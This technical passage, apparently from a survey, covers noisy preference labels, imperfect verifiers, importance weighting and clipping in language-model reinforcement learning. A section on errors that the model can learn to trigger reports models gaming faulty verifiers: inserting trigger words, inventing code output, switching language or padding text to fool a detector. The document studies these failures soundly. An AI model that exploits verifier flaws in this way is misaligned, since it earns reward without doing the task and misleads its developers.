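The subtracted term cancels out if the two labels agree. If they disagree, it can dominate. Suppose people have labeled a quarter of the pairs, and let $m$ be the margin in favour of the human choice. A disputed pair then contributes

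$$\ell(-m)+4\left[\ell(m)-\ell(-m)\right]=\ell(m)-3m,$$

which falls without limit. The slope approaches −3, nine times as steep as that of robust DPO with 20% wrong labels. Pham and colleagues write the same objective with a single combined target for each pair. An ordinary target is 0 or 1, but for disputed pairs theirs is 4 or −3. They describe this as an amplified correction that also influences similar unlabeled pairs. Their convergence proof assumes that the model's scores stay within fixed limits, which again excludes the runaway case.

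The slope of the loss on a disputed pair is minus the number of machine-only pairs per human label. Adding machine labels makes this slope steeper, but it also makes disputed pairs a smaller share of the data, which limits the effect on the average loss. With a 20% disagreement rate and people labeling a quarter of the pairs, confidently fitting every label lowers the average loss by 0.15 per unit of margin. At that disagreement rate, the reduction cannot exceed 0.2 per unit of margin, however many machine labels the developer adds.

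The main experiment used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text and agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs. The measure was PickScore, an automatic prediction of human preference. With the image generator SDXL, DeDPO scored 22.83. DPO scored 22.61 when trained on the same mixture, 22.57 on the 1,250 human labels alone and 22.84 on 5,000 human labels. The older SD1.5 gave a similar result on this dataset, but on another dataset DeDPO scored slightly lower than DPO trained on the mixture.

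Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the machine-labeled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. This steepens the slope on a disputed pair from about −2.5 to −80, yet DeDPO's score only fell from 21.91 to 21.89. Two features of the training may have prevented a runaway: the learning rate was very low, and the method adds fresh random noise to the images at every step, which makes a pair harder to memorize.

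Part of DeDPO's gain may come from the stronger push on disputed pairs instead of from information in the machine labels. Labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text model, matched human choices only about half the time, as random guesses would. DeDPO with these labels still scored 21.90 on SD1.5, compared with 21.76 for DPO with human labels alone.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human preferences with a verifier, a program or model that gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifier's false-positive rate $\rho_+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho_-$ is the share of right answers it rejects.

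If these errors are random, an unbiased correction replaces each recorded reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) both develop corrections that make noisy rewards unbiased. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.5 and −0.17. A right answer then receives 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

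Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. These steps cancel the correction. Suppose the verifier accepts one of four answers. The raw rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the accepted answer gets 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. After correction, the average is still 0.25 but the standard deviation is 0.72, so the accepted answer gets 1.25/0.72 = 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as before.

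The correction shifts every reward by one constant and multiplies it by another. GRPO's normalization removes both whenever the error rates add up to less than 1.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, preserves the multiplication, so in this example the correction makes every update from the rewards 1.67 times as large. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction can also matter when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, because verifier errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that these errors make GRPO with such a penalty settle at a lower accuracy than it would with perfect rewards.

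### Restoring the scale in GRPO

For GRPO itself, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards, which changes the relative weight of different prompts. With the error rates above, verifier errors shrink the learning signal to 61% of its proper size when the model is right half the time, and to 38% when it is right 90% of the time.

The method estimates the true variance by subtracting the part due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. The estimate is unbiased but can be negative. For example, it is −0.33 if the verifier accepts seven of eight answers, more than the 70% it would accept on average even from a perfect model. When the estimate is negative, the method replaces it with a small positive number, which brings back some bias, as the non-negative correction does.

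In one experiment, a verifier with error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics from 74.3% to 62.2% under Dr. GRPO, and the correction raised it to 68.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B and lower error rates, the corrected model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. But an unbiased correction should do no more than match the clean gradient on average, so random variation between runs may explain the gain at least as well.

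They also used two existing reward models as verifiers and estimated the error rates from labeled examples. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO.

| Verifier | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that correcting the rewards alone is harmful. But by their own argument, GRPO cancels that correction, so the two runs had essentially the same training signal. The 3.7-point difference is more likely random variation, and it is larger than the full method's 2.6-point gain. Gains for code were smaller. With a verifier that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction under Dr. GRPO raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another.

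Cai and colleagues report that both the unbiased correction and a second, "forward" correction improved on uncorrected training. They also report that the forward correction converged faster and remained stable when the verifier made more errors.

### Does random noise change the outcome?

With random errors, the average recorded reward of a policy with accuracy $p$ is $\rho_++(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p$. This rises with $p$ as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so the best policy also has the highest recorded reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the training process and likewise finds that errors mainly slow learning down under this condition, but that training makes the model worse if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

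Experimental results conflict on how well this holds in practice. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing 40% of rewards did little damage. But in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen2.5 models trained with a faulty verifier stayed behind even with many more sampled answers per prompt. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier claims of robustness relied on contaminated data, and that truly wrong reference answers do serious harm.

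### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers a model currently gives, so it can change during training. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of those written in a persuasive style. If one in 11 wrong answers has that style at first, the overall false-positive rate is 10%. With a false-negative rate of 30%, the unbiased correction gives right answers an average reward of 1 and ordinary wrong answers −0.13, but persuasive wrong answers get 1.33, so training favours them over right answers.

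The uncorrected rewards also favor persuasive wrong answers, which average 0.9, over right ones, which average 0.7. The correction cannot fix this, because multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which answer to a prompt has the highest average reward.

Egashira and colleagues tested errors of this kind on decimal arithmetic, where they could compare a faulty verifier with a perfect one. One verifier accepted answers close to the right number. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, after which almost every answer received the same reward and learning stalled. Accepting errors on only one side of the right number lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse results.

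Other verifiers accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The effect on accuracy depended on whether the behaviour that came with the word helped or hurt the arithmetic.

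False negatives did less damage. When a verifier rejected every English answer, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates once, before training. They make their wrong examples by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct code, so the measured false-positive rate may not apply to the model's own mistakes, even at the start of training. Measuring the rate repeatedly would not solve the problem, because when it is high, a few rejected answers would dominate training. With a false-positive rate of 0.95 and no false negatives, the correction turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 1 and −19. Cai and colleagues update the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected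 answers, but this cannot detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped more in the arithmetic experiments. Using it in one step out of ten mostly restored learning in runs that would otherwise have stalled, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it in every second step to prevent the collapse.

Faulty verifiers don't always lead to such exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with software tests that were naturally too weak, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs. The average error rate concealed that these programs were concentrated in tasks that an automatic inspection of the code could have identified in advance.

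## Importance weights in reinforcement learning of language models

Even with a perfect verifier, training can push a language model in the wrong direction if the scored responses come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. Importance weights can correct for the difference, as they do for an advertising log. But a response contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own probability ratio, and the exact weight is the product of these ratios.

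### Rollouts and the policy gradient

A rollout is a response that a model generates during training. The advantage $A(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its reward minus a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO. Training then follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

A step in this direction makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

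The formula requires on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy $\pi$. If the responses come from another policy $\mu$, the data are off-policy and the average gradient is biased.

A language model usually gets fresh data every few updates, so it has less opportunity to memorize its data than an ad system trained on a fixed log. But each update also changes the policy that generates later batches, so errors can carry over into that data.

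### Why the data are off-policy

Generating long responses is slow. To save time, many systems keep generating while training continues, so some rollouts come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

Rollouts can be off-policy even when the system waits for each update to finish. Developers usually generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP. Computers round the result of each calculation, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get different answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM sometimes gave a token a probability of 1 when FSDP gave it a probability of 0, although both had loaded the same model. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some developers generate responses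 at lower numerical precision to save time, which widens the gap.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or "experts". A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its parameters for every token. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two engines selected the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of the positions tested. The engines' log-probabilities for candidate tokens differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases, compared with 0.003% in the dense model.

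In four training runs described by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model learned steadily for a while, then collapsed as its gradients suddenly grew. Some of these runs were supposed to be on-policy.

### The weight of a whole response

The exact importance weight of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$W=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

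where the prefix $h_t$ consists of the prompt and all tokens before position $t$. Multiplying each response's gradient by $W$ makes the average gradient correct, because $\mu$ cancels just as the logging probabilities do in IPS.

The cost is variance. At any prefix, the average of $r_t$ over the sampler's choices is 1. Suppose the average of $r_t^2$ is 1.01, which means that the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%. Averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the first gives

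$$\mathbb E[W^2]=1.01^{\,T}.$$

If the per-token second moment is 1.01, $\mathbb E[W^2]$ is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a batch of 21,000 responses has an effective sample size of roughly one. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed, the median weight is about 0.007, and the average is 1 only because a few responses have enormous weights. Closer agreement between the engines only delays the problem until responses are longer. With a per-token second moment of 1.001, $\mathbb E[W^2]$ reaches 22,000 at 10,000 tokens.

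*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the weights can span several orders of magnitude in long agentic traces, which record a model working through a task in many steps. According to Li and Liu (2025), bias pushes training toward the wrong solution, while high variance can halt it.

### What token weights leave uncorrected

Many systems instead multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio $r_t$ alone. In the example, the average squared weight is then 1.01 at any length. But this ratio corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for how often the sampler reaches each prefix.

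Suppose the inference engine starts a solution with algebra 50% of the time, the training engine would do so 60% of the time, and both give every later token the same probability. The exact weight of an algebra solution is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Token-level weighting applies 1.2 to the first token and 1 to all the others, so algebra solutions have too little influence on what the model learns about later steps.

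*Baselines and Score Centering* shows that token weights give an unbiased gradient for a surrogate objective instead of the true one. The surrogate guarantees only that an update improves on the current inference policy.

The error can grow quickly with response length. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bias of an uncorrected gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. One factor of $T$ arises because the two engines' prefixes diverge as the response gets longer, and the other because the gradient is a sum over $T$ tokens.

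Some methods lie between the two extremes. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios only up to the current token, which corrects for the prefix and avoids the variance from later tokens. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) points out that these products still become extreme near the end of a long response. It replaces the product of the earlier ratios with their minimum, so a token has little influence if the current policy is unlikely to generate its prefix.

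In practice, the token ratio often has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the response, as run in the training engine. The first factor reflects updates made since the response was generated, which PPO clipping is designed to limit. The second reflects only the disagreement between engines. The training library verl keeps all three policies separate. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains models to plan for robots, multiplies a PPO ratio by a capped version of the second factor.

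### How large the engine ratios become

Yu and colleagues studied the second factor, $k=p/q$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the sampled token and $q$ is the inference engine's. They describe the disagreement in terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the two engines' log-odds, so that $e^\varepsilon$ is the ratio of their odds. Then

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

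The same disagreement therefore affects $k$ much more for a token whose probability is well below 1. If the training engine's odds are three times the inference engine's, $k$ is 2 for a token with $p=0.5$ but only 1.02 for one with $p=0.99$.

After reinforcement learning on a small mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues had both engines score about 511,000 tokens from an earlier stage of the same run. The average of $e^\varepsilon$ was 7.07, and the average of its square was 9.2 million. A single token with an odds ratio of about 2.2 million would be enough to produce the second average.

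High confidence reduces the effect of many extreme values. After multiplying $e^\varepsilon$ by $1-p$, the average was 0.16 and the average square was 22.9. For a batch of $n$ independent tokens whose individual gradients have length at most $b$, the mean squared error of the exactly weighted gradient is at most

$$\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb E[k^2].$$

The measurements put $\mathbb E[k^2]$ between 22.9 and about 24.2. Without weights, the corresponding number is 1, so exact correction makes this bound more than twenty times as large. The comparison covers only variance, not the bias of the uncorrected gradient. It also compares upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

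Tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, because a ratio below 1 can't be far from 1 in absolute terms. Limiting large ratios is therefore enough to control the variance.

### Caps and masks on tokens

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which replaces $k$ with $\min(k,C)$. With $C=2$, the cap affects a token with $p=0.2$ when the engines' odds differ by a factor of more than 2.25, but affects a token with $p=0.99$ only when they differ by a factor of more than 101. The bias therefore falls mainly on tokens where several continuations are plausible.

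IcePop (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses $k$ as the weight if it lies between two limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and otherwise masks the token by setting its weight to zero. This also removes tokens below the lower limit, which TIS keeps, although they add almost nothing to the variance. The bias again falls mainly on uncertain tokens. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless prefer masking because, they argue, models trained with TIS may stop improving as training continues.

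Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), the method of Yu and colleagues, limits the odds ratio instead of the probability ratio. If the odds ratio may not exceed $1+\lambda$, the weight becomes

$$\min\{k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\}.$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 2.84 for a token with $p=0.2$ and 1.023 for one with $p=0.99$. CIS is looser than a fixed cap of 2 for tokens with $p$ below about 0.565 and tighter for the rest. It had less than half the bias of TIS on tokens with $p$ below 0.3, but more bias than TIS on tokens with high $p$. The overall bias was 0.0064 for CIS and 0.0078 for TIS, measured on the model before reinforcement learning.

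CIS limits the most extreme disagreements at every level of confidence, but like all token-level methods it leaves the distribution of prefixes uncorrected.

### Caps and masks on whole responses

Liu and colleagues apply the same operations to the whole response. Seq-TIS uses $\min(W,C)$, and Seq-MIS (masked importance sampling) uses $W$ but discards any response whose weight exceeds $C$. $W$ includes the prefix correction, but both methods remove much of that correction from long responses.

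Suppose again that $\mathbb E[r_t^2]=1.01$ and the log-ratios are independent and normal. Masking responses with weights above 2 discards about 12% of 100-token responses, which hold 42% of the total weight. At 1,000 tokens, it discards only 4% of responses, but these hold 91% of the weight. Capping weights at 2 keeps 16% of the total weight at this length, compared with 9% for masking. With either method, the updates for long responses are much too small, and the bias affects every token in a masked or capped response.

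*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes sequence-level correction as more stable than TIS but slow to converge because of its high variance. A later version of the correction, from Liu and colleagues, discards responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios, which does not automatically become extreme as responses get longer. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses this rule.

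Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) weights the entire response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, $W^{1/T}$. This keeps the weight close to 1, but it is no longer an unbiased importance weight. *VESPO* (2026) points out that responses of different lengths get the same weight if their average log-ratio is the same. With an average log-ratio of 0.001, the exact weight is about 1.1 for 100 tokens and 22,000 for 10,000 tokens, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001. VESPO instead reduces extreme weights with a smooth function of $W$ that does not depend on length.

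### How the corrections compare

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, over three training runs per method.

| Method | Weight on a token's gradient | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 1 | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
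| Exact token ratio | $k$ | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | $\min(k,C)$ | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | $k$ inside the limits, otherwise 0 | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Seq-TIS | $\min(W,C)$ | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Seq-MIS | $W$ up to $C$, otherwise 0 | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | $W^{1/T}$ | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | $\min\{k,1+\lambda(1-p)\}$ | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the highest average for all three models, but it led the next best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which was often about the standard deviation between runs. Exact token weights did slightly better than no correction on two models, despite their much larger error bound. The order of the other methods varied. GSPO came second on the largest model but brought no improvement on the smallest.

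The responses were also short, averaging about 128 tokens in the measurement of engine ratios. These results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where a model writes thousands of tokens and errors in the prefix distribution have longer to accumulate.

Further tests on the smallest model support the view that it matters which weights are biased. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% that CIS affected, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%. Adding a lower limit to CIS, which raised the smallest weights, reduced accuracy to 6.0%. Small weights limit the influence of tokens to which the training engine assigns very low probability, so raising them adds bias where there was little variance to remove.

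CIS also needs a safeguard against rounding in the stored probabilities. When a token's probability is very close to 1, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding would trigger it, rather than real disagreement. CIS therefore keeps the $1-p$ in the cap from falling below 0.005. Without this limit, accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%.

### When a correction only delays collapse

A capped weight can stabilize one update without removing the cause of the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, just as the engines' disagreement began to grow. Most of the capped and masked corrections they tried extended training, but those runs eventually collapsed more completely than the uncorrected run. Only token-level TIS prevented the collapse. According to Qi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found token-level correction insufficient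 and sequence-level correction more stable, so neither level is reliably safer.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, offer an explanation for the growing mismatch. Let $X$ be a token's contribution to the training objective. If the inference engine supplies the tokens, the average contribution at a given prefix is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{infer}}[X]=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[X/k]=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[X]+\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{train}}(X,1/k),$$

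because $1/k$ averages 1 under the training engine. The covariance is an error term. It is positive when the inference engine oversamples tokens that contribute more to the objective. Dong and colleagues argue that optimization can pursue this term and thereby widen the disagreement between engines. They call this "objective-level hacking", by analogy with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its verifier.

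In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, TIS improved validation accuracy and slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it. Tighter token-level clipping of the update ratio made the mismatch grow faster. Both results fit the explanation, but they do not show directly that training was exploiting the covariance, because changing the weights also affects training in other ways.

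*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated the engine disagreement from the effect of stale rollouts. The experiments trained small dense models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for 40 steps. One inference engine ran at low precision with up-to-date parameters, and another ran at normal precision but kept the initial parameters throughout. The low-precision engine's error stayed at about 0.02 per token in log-probability. The stale engine's error grew by two orders of magnitude, because every update moved the trained model further from it. That gap then biased the next update, which could widen the gap further.

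They also tested score centering, a method by Marek and Ryabinin. With on-policy data, a constant advantage has no effect on average, because the average gradient of a token's log-probability is zero at any prefix. This average is not zero with off-policy data, so a constant advantage pushes the model toward or away from the sampler, much as a constant added to every loss distorts an IPS score. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each prefix. The table shows test accuracy for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

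| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering was enough to handle the constant error, but the growing error also required importance weights. The weights stopped working in a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a stale sampler. At step 11, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch, and the model began to move away from the result of on-policy training. By step 40, its accuracy was 0.5%, down from 33.4% before training.

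Li and colleagues therefore copy the current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Their full method, which also centers the gradient and clips the ratio, reached 51.9%, close to the 57.6% that on-policy training reached. Each of its three runs needed only one such copy.

Without the refresh, two of the three runs collapsed. The usual check did not detect the collapse because the trained model still looked normal on prefixes generated by the stale sampler. In the trained model's own responses, about 90% of the divergence from the initial model came from tokens that had a probability below 0.001 under the initial model. The stale sampler almost never produced those tokens, so the data contained hardly any of them for importance weights to correct.

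The engine error stayed constant in this study but grew in Dong and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model for hundreds of steps, whereas these runs trained dense models for 40.

Some collapses have other causes. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a paper on training models to work with scientific software, reports a run whose reward fell while the effective sample size stayed between 95% and 98%.

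### Reducing the mismatch itself

Qi and colleagues trace the engine mismatch to BF16, the number format that most developers use for training. BF16 covers a very wide range of values but stores them coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision. Its next number after 1 is about 1.00098, so its rounding errors are roughly eight times smaller. However, FP16's narrower range can turn very small gradients into zero. The standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

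Switching to FP16 brought the engines' probabilities much closer together and made training more stable with every algorithm Qi and colleagues tested. The switch did not simply make the model better at answering, since before reinforcement learning a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on one mathematics competition in both formats (62.4% in BF16 and 63.1% in FP16).

Reducing the mismatch also has advantages over using weights. Weights make training optimize the training engine's policy, but users get responses from the inference engine, and the best parameters for one may not be the best for the other. Qi and colleagues also estimate that the usual corrections increase the computation needed for training by about 25%.

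Zhang and colleagues found that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their tests. In the mixture-of-experts experiments of Yu and colleagues, it raised average accuracy by only 0.0 to 0.3 percentage points over uncorrected BF16 training. Higher precision makes the engines less likely to select different experts, but doesn't rule this out.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* uses routing replay, which records the experts the inference engine selected and makes the training engine use the same ones. This substantially reduced the KL divergence between the engines and the number of extreme disagreements, but it cannot remove every difference. Yu and colleagues found that even at positions where both engines had selected the same experts in all layers, the engines' log-probabilities differed about three times as much as in the dense model, possibly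 because the engines had selected different experts earlier in the response. Expert selection also changes as the model learns. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* that these changes made importance ratios increasingly volatile before training collapsed.

A lower learning rate can limit the mismatch without changing either engine. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth in *Beyond Precision*, the mismatch stayed small for much longer, but learning was slower. Their alternative starts at the normal rate and uses a sudden increase in response length to time later reductions. In their runs, responses grew from about 1,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens around step 100. The method then halves the rate at regular intervals, each 1.8 times as long as the time before the increase, until the rate reaches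 a tenth of its original value. This stabilized training and raised peak accuracy for both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. The timing rule comes from those experiments, however, and tasks without such an increase in length would need another signal.

### Objectives for off-policy data

A developer can also leave the weights out. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses this case, in which every correction weight is 1. The variance due to the weights disappears, but there is a bias that grows with the mismatch between the policy and its data, starting from zero when the data is on-policy. This approach therefore needs a separate limit on how far the policy can move from its data. Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, likewise recommend restraining policy updates and choosing the training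 data deliberately.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, build that limit into the objective. They look for the policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the sampler $\mu$. For each response, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

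Their method, OAPL, estimates $V^*$ from a group of responses and minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation, with $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$. If the estimate of $V^*$ is accurate, the same policy is optimal whichever responses the sampler draws. Regression on rewards has the same property.

OAPL's objective also gives each response a finite target. Suppose one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. With $\beta=1$, the estimate of $V^*$ is 0.36. The loss is lowest when the model makes the right answer 1.9 times as likely as it was under the sampler and each wrong answer 0.7 times as likely. The model could keep increasing an importance-weighted score by raising the right answer's probability all the way to 1. OAPL limits how much a network gains by memorizing the batch, but does not prevent it from doing so.

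The ratio still includes every token, but the objective uses its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens, so one unusual token cannot multiply the influence of all the others. However, the best policy for this objective stays close to the sampler instead of simply maximizing reward. OAPL periodically copies the trained model to the sampler, so the policy can still move far from its starting point over many rounds.

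In the experiments, OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance sampling on three mathematics competitions. On programming problems, it matched or outperformed DeepCoder, a publicly available model trained with a version of GRPO, while using about a third as many training responses. Ritter and colleagues let the sampler fall as many as 400 updates behind in the programming runs, without importance weights.

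## What PPO clipping does to the gradient

OAPL keeps a policy close to its data by building a penalty into the objective. GRPO and many related methods instead use clipping, a rule from proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017). Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio outside a set interval. It deletes part of the gradient, which biases the rest.

### The four cases

PPO usually makes several updates from each batch of responses. Let $r_t$ be the current policy's probability for a token divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the response, and let $A$ be the advantage. For each token, PPO maximizes

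$$\min\big(r_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. A common choice is $\varepsilon=0.2$, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO averages the same expression over the tokens in a group of responses and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty.

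Taking the smaller of the two values produces four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to $1+\varepsilon$ | $r_tA$ | $A\,\nabla r_t$ |
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | $(1+\varepsilon)A$ | 0 |
| Negative | $1-\varepsilon$ or more | $r_tA$ | $A\,\nabla r_t$ |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $(1-\varepsilon)A$ | 0 |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability ratio has already passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours. If earlier updates have halved the probability of a token with a positive advantage, later updates can still raise it.

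A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 also keeps its gradient. Because $\nabla r_t=r_t\nabla\ln\pi$, the gradient pushes that token's log-probability down five times as strongly as it would at a ratio of 1. PPO clipping therefore does not cap the weights of tokens with negative advantages, whereas the caps used for engine mismatch apply whether the advantage is positive or negative.

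### Ratios can still leave the interval

At the first update on a batch, the old and current policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, and the learning rate alone determines how far the policy moves. Clipping therefore does nothing if a developer makes only one update per batch. The exception is when the ratio includes differences between the inference and training engines, which can move it away from 1 even at the first update.

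Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, a single parameter sets the log-odds, and the first token has a probability of 0.1. If that token has an advantage of 1 and the learning rate is 1, one step raises its log-odds by 0.9 and its probability to about 0.21. The ratio is now about 2.1, above the limit of 1.2. At the next update this token's gradient is zero, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back under the limit. Updates on other tokens can push the ratio even higher, because all tokens share the network's parameters.

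Proofs about PPO therefore need separate limits on how far the policy moves. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes both a limit on the KL divergence from the old policy and a minimum probability for every relevant action, which bounds the ratios.

### Why the gradient is biased

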